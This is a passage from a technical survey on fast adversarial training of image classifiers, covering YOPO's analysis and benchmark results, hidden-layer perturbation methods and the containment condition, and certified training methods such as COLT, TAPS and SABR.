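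The analysis requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also requires the loss to be strongly concave in the perturbation near the maximum, meaning that it curves downward in every direction by at least a fixed amount. The step size must be smaller than 1/L, where L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes. This is a usual condition for plain gradient ascent, whose steps become shorter as the slope flattens, but sign steps keep their full length even near the maximum. The guarantee also applies to the best perturbation found along the way, whereas YOPO continues from the latest one.

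Seidman and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST by training classifiers for ten epochs with m = 5 and m = 10 and varying n. Accuracy fell once n became too large, which agrees with the bound, but a short experiment on handwritten digits cannot establish the best n for other networks. Zhang and colleagues used n = 10 on the same dataset. The permitted change per pixel there is nearly ten times as large as on CIFAR-10, which leaves more room for long rounds.

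### Where the objection and the bound agree

The following example can be solved exactly, meets the conditions of the bound, and has a linear first layer. The first layer passes a single number δ on unchanged, and the loss is −½(δ − d)², which is highest at δ = d. The frozen gradient is d − δ, the distance to d at the start of the round. With plain gradient steps and no clipping, n first-layer updates multiply that distance by 1 − nα. The table shows the distance left after five rounds with α = 0.2, as a share of the distance before the first round.

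| Cheap updates per round (n) | Equivalent single step (nα) | Distance left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 12 | 2.4 | 538% |

A few extra updates strengthen the attack considerably, but too many make it worse than no attack at all. At n = 10, each round overshoots the maximum and lands equally far on the other side. The outdated gradient in the bound is here the same thing as the overly long step that Zhu and colleagues describe. The two accounts agree for a linear first layer, and under both, a moderate n can improve the attack.

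The example also shows that a comparison can easily overstate the benefit of the first-layer updates. YOPO-5-3 leaves 1% of the distance, while fifteen ordinary steps of 0.2, each with a fresh gradient, leave 3.5% and use three times as many full passes. This gain comes entirely from a better step size, because five ordinary steps of 0.6 also leave 1%.

### What remains unexplained for ReLU networks

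Neither account explains why YOPO works on the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. The bound has a more basic problem than the kinks in ReLU. Within any region of input space where no ReLU unit switches on or off, the class scores are linear in the input, leaving normalization layers aside. Cross-entropy is convex in those scores, so within each region the loss curves upward or stays straight as the input changes. This is the opposite of strong concavity, so the quadratic example above has no counterpart inside these regions. Apart from flat stretches, the loss's maxima lie at the edge of the ε-ball or at kinks between regions.

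Zhu and colleagues' objection needs no such conditions, and the equality it rests on is exact. It establishes what the first-layer updates do when that layer is linear, but not whether five steps of 6 make a better attack for training than five steps of 2. That depends on how many pixels would have changed direction if YOPO had recomputed p partway through the round. If few would, the long step ends up where several PGD steps would have and avoids most of their computation. Zhu and colleagues call the reasons for YOPO's success obscure.

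Part of that success may come from training the weights on the intermediate perturbations, which the TRADES version does not do. With a linear first layer, TRADES-YOPO-3-4 is equivalent to TRADES with three attack steps, each four times as long, so any advantage it shows comes from the step size.

### Choosing m and n

Zhang and colleagues' rule of thumb for the product m × n cannot be enough to choose m and n, because it counts a fresh gradient and a reused one equally. YOPO-5-3 and YOPO-3-5 have the same product, but (n − 1)² is 4 for YOPO-5-3 and 16 for YOPO-3-5, and YOPO-5-3 was about five to seven points more robust on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20.

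This result is consistent with the bound but does not confirm it, because YOPO-5-3 also computes two more fresh gradients per batch, trains the weights on two more perturbations, and started with a learning rate of 0.04 instead of 0.067. A comparison that kept m at 5 and changed only the step length would remove these differences. With a linear first layer, this comparison would not need the extra first-layer steps, because n and α affect the perturbation only through their product. For example, YOPO-5-1 with a step of 6 trains on the same perturbations as YOPO-5-3 with a step of 2.

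## How much robustness and time did You Only Propagate Once deliver?

In the original experiments, YOPO trained CIFAR-10 classifiers about as robust as those from PGD-10 training in less than a fifth of the time. Much of that saving came from training for fewer epochs, which has little to do with attacking through the first layer. Researchers who later trained their own models with YOPO and tested them with AutoAttack measured robust accuracy between 33% and 45%, in most cases well below what they measured with PGD training.

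### The original results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained their small network for 55 epochs with each method, let each pixel change by up to 0.3, and tested the result with PGD-40. Accuracy under this attack was 96.27% after YOPO-5-10 training and 96.56% after PGD-40 training. YOPO took less than 250 seconds to reach the level of the best earlier results, compared with more than 1,250 seconds for PGD-40.

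PGD training with fewer steps did much worse, at 77.00% with ten steps and 42.39% with five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cutting steps harms robustness, but the cause may be the step size. The usual step size on MNIST is 0.01. Five such steps move a pixel by at most 0.05, a sixth of the limit, while the fifty updates of YOPO-5-10 could move it by 0.5. If all the runs used this step size, PGD-5 and PGD-10 could barely move from their random starting points, and a larger step might have helped them without extra computation.

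On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues limited perturbations to 8 on the brightness scale and tested with PGD-20 at a step size of 2. They trained two networks, the pre-activation ResNet-18 and the much larger Wide ResNet-34, which has 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. For this comparison, they tabulated total training times only for the larger network. The last column divides those times by the number of epochs, 105 for PGD and 40 for YOPO.

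| Training | ResNet-18, PGD-20 | Wide ResNet-34, PGD-20 | Wide ResNet-34, unaltered images | Minutes | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 32.51% | 39.18% | 90.07% | 1,134 | 10.8 |
| PGD-5 | 37.78% | 43.85% | 89.65% | 1,574 | 15.0 |
| PGD-10 | 41.61% | 47.04% | 87.30% | 2,713 | 25.8 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 38.18% | 43.04% | 87.27% | 299 | 7.5 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 44.72% | 47.98% | 86.70% | 476 | 11.9 |

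YOPO-5-3 was 3.1 points more robust than PGD-10 on the smaller network and 0.9 points more robust on the larger. The tables give no standard deviations, so the 0.9-point gap is weak evidence of a difference. YOPO-3-5 saved more time but was 4 points less robust than PGD-10 on the larger network, close to PGD-5. Training that network without an attack took 233 minutes. Free training with eight repeats, run from its official code, reached 47.00% robust accuracy in 667 minutes. YOPO-5-3 took about twice as long as ordinary training and a little over two-thirds as long as free training.

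Zhang and colleagues also tried the Carlini-Wagner attack, which raises the top wrong class's score relative to the correct class's instead of raising the cross-entropy loss. On ResNet-18, all five methods had between 54% and 60% accuracy under this attack, far above their PGD-20 results. Because it was weaker than PGD-20 here, it adds little to the comparison.

The PGD-10 accuracy for the larger network may not come from the run that took 2,713 minutes. In *cifar10 challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited others to attack a network they had trained. Their leaderboard lists the same accuracy under PGD-20, 47.04%, and their published accuracy on unaltered images, 87.3%, is also the same. If Zhang and colleagues copied these figures, the row combines the accuracy of a network trained with PGD-7 and the running time of PGD-10. The time comparison would still be valid, but the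 claim of equal robustness would depend on a network that another group trained with its own code and schedule.

### What made up the 5.7-fold speed-up

YOPO trained in 476 minutes and PGD-10 in 2,713, a speed-up of 5.7 times. YOPO ran for 40 epochs instead of 105, which accounts for a factor of 2.6. Each epoch took 11.9 minutes instead of 25.8, which accounts for the remaining factor of 2.2.

The factor of 2.2 matches the ratio of full passes if the experiments used YOPO's general version, which they probably did. PGD-10 takes 11 full passes per batch, while YOPO-5-3 takes about six in its step-by-step version and about five in its general version, giving ratios of 1.8 and 2.2. The epoch times also point to the general version. YOPO-5-3 has two more rounds than YOPO-3-5 and takes 4.4 minutes longer per epoch, or 2.2 minutes per round. At that rate, five rounds take 11 of YOPO-5-3's 11.9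 minutes, which leaves too little time for a sixth pass.

The factor of 2.6 depends on the training schedules. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for 105 epochs because that was common practice, and YOPO for 40, which they describe as much longer than it needs to converge. YOPO may need fewer epochs, but to show this they would have had to train with PGD-10 on a short schedule too. At 25.8 minutes per epoch, 40 epochs of PGD-10 would take about 1,030 minutes, and YOPO's advantage would shrink to the factor of 2.2.

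There is evidence that PGD training does well on short schedules. In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee (2021) trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with PGD-7 for 30 epochs. It kept 48.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test than the PGD-20 attack under which YOPO kept 47.98%.

### The TRADES runs as a cleaner measure

The experiments with TRADES avoid the problem of unequal schedules because Zhang and colleagues trained the pre-activation ResNet-18 for 105 epochs with all three methods, using the same batch size and GPU model. The YOPO versions also leave out the reuse of intermediate perturbations.

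| Training | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-10 | 86.14% | 44.50% | 633 |
| TRADES-YOPO-3-4 | 87.82% | 46.13% | 259 |
| TRADES-YOPO-2-5 | 88.15% | 42.48% | 218 |

With three rounds, training was 2.4 times faster and the network was 1.6 points more robust. With two rounds, training was 2.9 times faster, but the network was 2 points less robust. The best estimate is therefore that the first-layer attack makes training about 2.4 times faster, with no visible loss of robustness under PGD-20.

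This result still doesn't show that the updates computed through only the first layer are useful in themselves. Zhang and colleagues did not compare them with three ordinary attack steps, each four times as long, which would have the same effect if the first layer is linear. They also tested these networks only with PGD-20 and the Carlini-Wagner attack, both of which can overstate robustness.

### The official code under AutoAttack

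Croce and Hein included YOPO in their survey of published defenses. They did not have the original weights, so they retrained a Wide ResNet-34 with the official code. It reached 87.20% accuracy on unaltered images, half a point more than the YOPO paper reported, and 44.83% under AutoAttack.

| Network | Architecture | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOPO | Wide ResNet-34 | 47.98% | 44.83% |
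| PGD-7 (Mądry and colleagues) | Wide ResNet-34 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| One-step training (Wong and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Free training (Shafahi and colleagues) | Wide ResNet-34 | 46.19% | 41.47% |

YOPO lost 3.2 points under the stronger test and the PGD-7 network lost 3.0, so the original evaluation overstated the robustness of both by about as much. The individual attacks show no obvious sign of gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the YOPO network with 55.08% accuracy, while the gradient attacks reduced it to between 44.85% and 46.15%. If the network were masking its gradients, Square Attack would probably have done better relative to the gradient attacks.

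The one-step network of Wong and colleagues came within 1.6 points of YOPO despite being much smaller. PGD training had also improved since 2017. YOPO had matched an early PGD network, but better ones in the same survey were 4 to 9 points ahead. A PGD-trained ResNet-50 by Engstrom and colleagues kept 49.25% accuracy under attack, and a Wide ResNet by Rice and colleagues, twice as wide as the YOPO network, kept 53.42%.

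All these figures are now far from the best. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard based mainly on AutoAttack, the YOPO network ranks 78th for CIFAR-10. The leading network, a much larger Wide ResNet published in 2024, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. Size and data account for only part of the difference, because a network with the same architecture as YOPO's reaches 58.04% without additional images.

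### Retraining by other groups

Croce and Hein compared networks that different groups had trained in different ways. Park and Lee instead ran all the methods themselves, on the same architecture and hardware, as baselines for their own method, which perturbs hidden layers. They used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, the usual perturbation limit of 8, and a learning rate that rose to 0.2 over 12 epochs and fell to zero over the next 18. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has slightly larger photographs in 200 classes.

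The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with standard deviations in parentheses, and training time in minutes. Two of the one-step methods have additions meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Gradient alignment penalizes a network when its input gradient points in a different direction after a small random change to the image. The checkpoint method tests several points along the attack step and picks a suitable step length for each image.

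| Training | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time | Tiny ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 48.65 (0.08) | 383.2 | 26.00 (0.20) | 392.1 | 18.78 (0.14) | 3,098.3 |
| FGSM, gradient alignment | 46.22 (0.30) | 297.9 | 24.07 (0.15) | 240.5 | 18.34 (0.07) | 2,032.2 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 41.02 (0.20) | 119.4 | 18.67 (0.03) | 117.1 | 6.06 (0.18) | 911.6 |
| FGSM, checkpoints | 39.38 (0.24) | 121.4 | 0.09 (0.09) | 101.5 | 5.26 (5.98) | 753.0 |
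| YOPO-5-3 | 32.79 (3.65) | 62.5 | 13.94 (1.82) | 65.0 | 13.94 (1.61) | 511.5 |
| FGSM, random start | 0.44 (0.50) | 99.7 | 0.00 (0.00) | 100.9 | 8.41 (9.73) | 787.5 |
| FGSM | 0.00 (0.00) | 100.5 | 0.00 (0.00) | 99.9 | 6.63 (9.38) | 779.8 |

YOPO was the fastest method on every dataset. It was about six times faster than PGD-7, but 16 points less robust on CIFAR-10. It did not collapse, as plain FGSM did. On Tiny ImageNet it was much more robust than free training and every one-step method in the table except gradient alignment, which took four times as long. One of the YOPO rows may contain a copying error, because the mean accuracies for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are identical (13.94% under AutoAttack and 51.45% on unaltered images), although the standard deviations differ.

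*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports a similar comparison on the same 28-layer architecture. YOPO-5-3, trained for 12 epochs, reached 40.23% accuracy under AutoAttack in 1.90 hours, while PGD-10 reached 51.27% in 8.49 hours. On a ResNet-18, YOPO reached 33.21% and PGD-10 reached 45.97%. In both cases YOPO trained about 4.5 times faster but scored 11 to 13 points lower.

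The same paper extends the comparison to ImageNet, with a thousand classes and a smaller limit of 2. PGD training required too much computation to run there, so free training is the natural baseline. On a ResNet-50, YOPO took 111.8 hours and kept 29.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, while free training took 108.3 hours and kept 40.80%. YOPO had no speed advantage on the largest dataset and was 11 points less robust.

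A third comparison, in *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023), gave YOPO a long schedule. It trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 110 epochs as the standard length. YOPO-5-3, which uses fifteen updates, reached 40.38% under AutoAttack in 118 minutes. PGD training with only two attack steps (PGD-2) was more robust and faster, reaching 43.81% at its last epoch in 77 minutes. On CIFAR-100, YOPO reached 18.31% in 148 minutes and PGD-2 reached 22.32% in 103 minutes. The CIFAR-10 results for YOPO call for some caution because its accuracy on unaltered images, 83.99%, is exactly the value that Zhang and colleagues published for their own 18-layer network. The match may be a coincidence, or the figure may have been borrowed.

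Two other 2019 papers used YOPO. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, YOPO-5-10 had 93.69% accuracy on MNIST under PGD-40, about 2.6 points less than in the original paper. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* used YOPO-5-3 as a substitute for PGD-20 training that takes less compute. Its baseline ResNet-34 had 38.77% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10.

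### Why two YOPO results differ by twelve points

Croce and Hein measured 44.83% robust accuracy using the official code, while Park and Lee measured 32.79% for the same YOPO setting, dataset, perturbation limit and attack. The difference must therefore come from the training. The table compares the main tests of YOPO-5-3 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Network | YOPO epochs | YOPO-5-3 under AutoAttack | PGD training under AutoAttack |
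|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | Wide ResNet-34 | 40 in the published schedule | 44.83% | 44.04% (PGD-7, trained by Mądry and colleagues) |
| *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* | Wide ResNet-28 | 12 | 40.23% | 51.27% (PGD-10) |
| *Fast Propagation is Better* | ResNet-18 | 110 as the standard length | 40.38% | 43.81% (PGD-2) |
| Park and Lee | Wide ResNet-28 | 30 as stated | 32.79% | 48.65% (PGD-7) |

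Park and Lee's network has six fewer layers, but this can explain little of the gap, because PGD training did well on that architecture and YOPO itself reached 40.23% on it in the 2022 comparison. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 12-point gap is more than three times the standard deviation that Park and Lee measured.

Training length is a better candidate, because Park and Lee's running time for YOPO is too short for 30 full epochs. Over 30 epochs, their times for PGD-7 and FGSM, which make eight and two full passes per batch, work out to 1.6 to 1.7 minutes for one full pass over the dataset. At that rate, 30 epochs of YOPO-5-3, with five or six passes per batch, should take between 240 and 310 minutes. Park and Lee report 62.5 minutes, which is less than their time for FGSM, even though FGSM does far less work per batch.

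Their figures for free training suggest a reason. They list it with 72 epochs and 119.4 minutes, or 1.66 minutes per epoch, which is the time a single full pass takes. They apparently counted each of the eight repeats as an epoch, which would make the 72 epochs nine runs through the data. If they counted YOPO's five rounds the same way, its 30 epochs were only six runs through the data, which would take 50 to 60 minutes. YOPO updates the weights only once per batch, so in that case it would have made a fifth as many weight updates as PGD-7.

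This would also fit the other results on wide networks, where YOPO's robust accuracy rises from 32.79% with about six epochs to 40.23% with 12 and 44.83% with 40. However, the figure of six epochs is inferred from the running times. Park and Lee state that every method except free training ran for 30 epochs, and a much faster implementation of YOPO could produce the same times.

The learning rate may also have contributed. YOPO adds up the gradients from its rounds, so the original experiments divided the initial rate of 0.2 by five. Park and Lee describe one schedule with a peak of 0.2 for all methods, but also say they kept the settings from the original papers. If they did not divide the rate, YOPO's largest weight updates were about five times too big, which could explain why its results varied so much between runs. They also used batches of 128 images instead of 256.

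None of these comparisons changed only one setting at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. Longer training would probably close part of the gap but use up much of the time saved. At Park and Lee's rate per pass, 40 epochs of YOPO-5-3 would take 320 to 410 minutes, about as long as the 30 epochs of PGD-7 with which they reached 48.65%.

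## When does robustness to hidden perturbations imply robustness to input perturbations?

Unlike YOPO, which perturbs the pixels, hidden-feature methods perturb the network's activations. Robustness to these perturbations guarantees robustness to input perturbations only if the perturbed activations include every activation an attacker can produce by changing the input. Choosing the perturbation size by convention does not ensure this, and one of the methods that do ensure it originally took two days to train a five-layer network.

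### The cost of attacking from layer l

Let h_l(x) be the activations that layer l produces for the input x, and let g_l be everything after that layer, so that the whole network is g_l(h_l(x)). A hidden perturbation at layer l is a vector η that changes each activation by at most a radius ρ. The inner maximization becomes

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\rho}\ \ell\big(g_l(h_l(x)+\eta),\,y\big)$$

Because h_l(x) stays fixed during the attack, each step runs through the later layers only. If the network has N layers that all need the same amount of computation, r attack steps and the weight update together cost

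$$r\Big(1-\frac{l}{N}\Big)+1$$

full passes. The single forward computation of h_l(x) adds nothing, because the weight update needs it anyway.

If the attack starts at layer 8 of 32, each step runs through 24 layers and takes three-quarters of the compute of a full pass. Ten steps and the weight update then take 8.5 full passes, 23% less than the 11 that PGD-10 needs. Starting at layer 16 lowers the total to 6, about the same as YOPO-5-3, and starting at layer 24 lowers it to 3.5. Large reductions require starting the attack deep in the network, but the more layers there are between the attack and the pixels, the harder it is to choose a radius that matches what an attacker can do.

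### The containment condition

For a given image, the reachable set consists of all activations h_l(x + δ) that permitted changes to the pixels can produce. The hidden ball consists of all points h_l(x) + η that the radius ρ permits. If the ball contains the reachable set, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(g_l(h_l(x+\delta)),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\rho}\ell\big(g_l(h_l(x)+\eta),y\big)$$

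Any altered image the attacker submits has activations at layer l that lie in the ball. If the later layers classify every point in the ball correctly, they also classify that image correctly.

The condition requires correct answers at every point in the ball, so a failed PGD attack does not prove robustness even when containment holds. Containment depends on the image and the current weights, so a radius that is large enough at the start of training may be too small by the end.

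Robustness to input perturbations does not imply robustness to hidden perturbations, because a network can classify every permitted image correctly and still fail at points in the hidden-layer ball that no permitted image maps to. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, found that the later layers of PGD-trained classifiers were easier to attack on their own than the whole networks were.

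Neither Kumari and colleagues nor Park and Lee choose a radius that guarantees containment. Kumari and colleagues set ρ in proportion to the average shift that PGD images cause at the chosen layer. Some images shift the activations further than the average, and PGD selects images that raise the loss, which may not be the ones that move the activations furthest. Park and Lee use 8/255 at every layer they perturb, the same radius as for the pixels, although activations and pixels have different units.

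### Choosing the radius from a Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant K if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of K. If K is such a constant for the first l layers, then

$$\|h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\|\ \le\ K\|\delta\|\ \le\ K\varepsilon$$

and any radius ρ ≥ Kε guarantees containment. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) uses the same inequality to convert a hidden guarantee into one for the input. If the later layers provably withstand every hidden change shorter than R, the whole network withstands every input change shorter than R/K. Building the first layers from operations that preserve lengths makes K equal to 1, so the guarantee reaches the input at full size.

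With ordinary layers, Kε is usually far too large. Computing the smallest valid K for a deep network is intractable, so the simplest bound multiplies the constants of the individual layers. This assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The gap can widen with depth. For eight layers that each at most double distances, the product is 256, which turns a pixel limit of 8/255 into a hidden radius of about 8.

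A global constant also has to hold for every pair of inputs, including pairs that look nothing like images, while containment concerns only the ε-ball around one image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that global constants are often much too loose and that sharper local bounds require a more careful analysis of the network around each point. Kumari and colleagues estimated local constants by adding random noise to images and recording the largest stretch. This sampling can miss the worst direction and underestimate the constant, so it can't guarantee containment, which requires an upper bound.

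### A two-dimensional example

Even the exact constant fits badly when a layer stretches some directions and shrinks others. Let the first part of a network be the linear map

$$h(x)=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}$$

and let ε = 0.1. An attacker can then move the first activation by up to 1 and the second by up to 0.01. A hidden ball with ρ = 0.1 covers a tenth of the reachable range in the first direction and ten times too much in the second.

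Training on this ball can make the network rely on the wrong feature. Suppose either activation alone is enough to identify the class, and for a typical image the first is 0.5 from its decision threshold and the second is 0.05 from its own. The hidden attack can push the second activation across its threshold but not the first, so the later layers learn to use the first and ignore the second. But an attacker who perturbs the input can change x₁ by 0.1, which moves the first activation by 1, well past its threshold. The second activation would have been safer to use, because no permitted change to x₂ moves it by more than 0.01.

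The Lipschitz radius is Kε = 1, which is exact in the first direction but a hundred times too large in the second. The hidden attack can now defeat both features, so training does not favor the safe one and may reduce accuracy without improving robustness to input perturbations.

Giving each activation its own radius solves the problem here. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes these radii layer by layer. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, it multiplies the vector of input radii by |W|, the matrix of the weights' absolute values. In the example, this gives radii of 1 and 0.01, which describe the reachable set exactly.

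The resulting box no longer matches the reachable set once a layer mixes its inputs. If the next layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, the reachable set becomes a slanted strip 2 long and 0.02 wide. The smallest upright box around it measures 1.43 on each side and has 51 times the strip's area. Most of the points a hidden attack could choose in this box correspond to no permitted input.

### How training can weaken the hidden attack

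The example kept the first layers fixed, but training changes them too, and the hidden loss does not penalize them for amplifying changes to the input. They receive only unaltered images, so the gradient for their weights depends on where those images land at layer l, not on how far a small pixel change would move them. If a faint pixel pattern correlates with the correct class, the first layers can amplify it until the classes lie far apart at layer l. The hidden ball then no longer reaches from one class to the other, but an attacker can still add the faint pattern to an image. The first activation in the example is such a feature, because its margin of 0.5 corresponds to only 0.05 in the input, half of what the attacker may change.

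Kumari and colleagues motivate hidden training by noting that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its earlier and later parts. Making the later part less sensitive lowers that product unless the earlier part becomes sensitive enough to offset the change.

Training can also escape the attack without learning anything about the images, simply by making all the activations larger. Multiply the output of the first l layers by a factor c, and let the later layers divide by c before doing anything else. The network's answers to real images stay the same, but under a hidden perturbation it now computes

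$$g_l\Big(\frac{c\,h_l(x)+\eta}{c}\Big)=g_l\Big(h_l(x)+\frac{\eta}{c}\Big)$$

so the effective radius is ρ/c. In a ReLU network this takes only larger weights and biases in one layer and smaller weights in the next. With c = 100, the ball in the example would cover a thousandth of the reachable range in the first direction instead of a tenth. The loss under the hidden attack could fall almost to the loss without an attack while robustness to input changes stayed exactly where it was.

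*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2017) dealt with this problem when training text classifiers on perturbed word embeddings. It normalized the embeddings to mean zero and variance one so that the model could not make the perturbation insignificant by learning very large embeddings.

Normalization fixes the overall scale but does not ensure containment. It sets the radius according to how much the activations vary across the data, whereas containment depends on how far an attacker can move them for a single image. By changing the input, an attacker may still easily move the activations along a direction in which they vary little from image to image.

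The two methods for image classifiers reduce these problems in other ways. Kumari and colleagues remeasure the shift for each batch, so the radius grows if the activations do. They also keep PGD images in the training loss, which penalizes first layers that amplify pixel changes. Park and Lee perturb the input together with two hidden layers. Both methods get some of their robustness from attacks on the input, so they do not rely on the containment condition alone.

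### Searching regions that contain every reachable activation

Certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove, can guarantee containment. Instead of choosing a radius, it encloses the reachable set in a simple shape and carries that shape through the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues by induction that the shape always contains the reachable set. If a region contains all reachable activations before a linear layer, its image contains all reachable activations after the layer, and an outer approximation of the ReLU preserves this containment. The region may also include activations that no input produces.

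*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) combined such regions with PGD in convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT). Its regions are zonotopes, the shapes produced by applying a linear map to a box. A zonotope would match the slanted strip in the example exactly, and becomes inexact only at ReLU units that are on for some points in the region and off for others.

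De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. Train the whole network with PGD on the input, using a slightly larger limit than the one to certify later.
2. Freeze the first layer and compute a zonotope that encloses its reachable activations.
3. Run PGD inside the zonotope and train the remaining layers on the points it finds. A penalty discourages ReLU units in the next layer from being on in one part of the region and off in another.
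4. Freeze one more layer and repeat, shifting gradually from the old loss to the new one at the start of each stage.

The frozen layers can't amplify input changes further or rescale their activations during a stage. They also can't learn to keep the zonotope small. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) points out that only the later layers adapt, by becoming robust to a region that may be much larger than necessary.

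Balunovic and Vechev reached 78.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and proved robustness for 60.5% of the test images against perturbations of up to 2 on the pixel brightness scale. The previous best results were 71.5% and 54.0%. De Palma and colleagues found that the original code took about 48 hours to train the five-layer network. SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), which published the code, warns that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

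### Training the first layers to keep the region small

TAPS, a method from Mao and colleagues, trains both parts of the network together. It uses IBP to enclose the reachable activations in a box, then runs PGD inside the box, with a separate attack for each wrong class. The backward pass is difficult because the point that PGD finds depends on the edges of the box, but PGD supplies no useful gradient for those edges.

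TAPS therefore adds a rule that it calls a gradient connector. For activation i, let the box run from a_i to b_i and let PGD end at z_i. The share of the gradient that passes to the lower edge is

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{z_i-a_i}{c\,(b_i-a_i)}\Big)$$

with c = 0.5, and the upper edge follows the mirrored rule. A point on an edge passes its full gradient to that edge, and the share falls to zero at the middle of the box. The loss now depends on the size of the box, so the first layers learn to amplify less in the directions that the attack exploits.

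PGD may miss the worst point of the box, so Mao and colleagues call TAPS unsound and use a separate program for certification. To make certification easier, they multiply the TAPS loss by the ordinary IBP loss, whose bounds hold for the whole box.

In one of their MNIST experiments, with a pixel limit of 0.3, a network trained on the TAPS loss alone withstood strong input attacks on 94.5% of the images, but the program could certify only 17.5%. When the IBP loss was included, the network withstood attacks on 94.0% and the program certified 93.6%. The test of the TAPS loss alone covered only part of the test set because certification took so long. The result still suggests that searching a containing region can make a network resistant to input attacks, but that proving this resistance requires further constraints on the network.

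The attack's starting layer affects the fit of the region and the training time. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2, Mao and colleagues obtained the highest certified accuracy, 61.56%, by starting early and leaving five of the six ReLU layers to PGD. Starting just before the last ReLU layer gave 57.48%, because the box was much looser by then. With a limit of 8, the late start was better, at 35.10% against 33.72%, which they attribute to harder optimization when PGD covers more layers. Training took 39 hours with the early start at a limit of 2 and 7.5 hours with the late start at a limit of 8.

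A loose region also changes which points the attack finds. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that strong hidden adversarial examples were easy to find in loose regions and lay far from the region's boundary. Lowering the loss at those points therefore does not necessarily tighten the region.

### Certified training without hidden attacks

Later methods get similar or better results by attacking the input. IBP-R, from De Palma and colleagues, runs PGD on the pixels using up to about twice the perturbation limit to be certified, and penalizes ReLU units that can be either on or off. SABR finds an adversarial image with PGD, then propagates a small box around it through the whole network. The table compares them on CIFAR-10 at limits of 2 and 8. The COLT and IBP-R rows come from De Palma and colleagues, who rewrote COLT to run several times faster. The other rows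 come from Mao and colleagues.

| Method | Where PGD acts | Accuracy, limit 2 | Certified, limit 2 | Training hours | Accuracy, limit 8 | Certified, limit 8 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | No attack | 66.84% | 52.85% | – | 48.94% | 34.97% | – |
| COLT | Input, then hidden layers | 78.37% | 61.88% | 8.5 | 51.94% | 28.73% | 2.9 |
| TAPS | One hidden layer | 75.09% | 61.56% | 39.2 | 49.76% | 35.10% | 7.5 |
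| IBP-R | Input | 78.19% | 61.97% | 2.6 | 51.43% | 27.87% | 1.6 |
| SABR | Input | 79.24% | 62.84% | – | 52.38% | 35.13% | – |

The comparison between COLT and IBP-R is the most direct, because both used the same networks and hardware. At the smaller limit they had the same accuracy and certified accuracy, but IBP-R trained in less than a third of the time. TAPS used a larger network and a different GPU, so its training time is only roughly comparable. It was slightly behind SABR at both limits, although a combination of TAPS and SABR reached 62.98% certified accuracy at the smaller limit.

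Certified accuracy is a stricter measure than the robust accuracy reported for YOPO and PGD training. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained many methods under the same conditions. Its PGD-trained MNIST network withstood attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.1 on 98.97% of the images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. TAPS had slightly lower accuracy under attack, 98.58%, but a certified accuracy of 98.52%.

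The most recent comparison, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), focuses on four methods, none of which attacks a hidden layer. SABR and MTL-IBP achieved the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

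These methods still give considerably lower accuracy on unaltered images than PGD training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) narrows this gap by training the certified network to imitate the last hidden activations of a PGD-trained one. The hidden activations are only a training target, and the attack still perturbs the pixels.

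## Do image classifiers trained on perturbed features resist attacks on the input?

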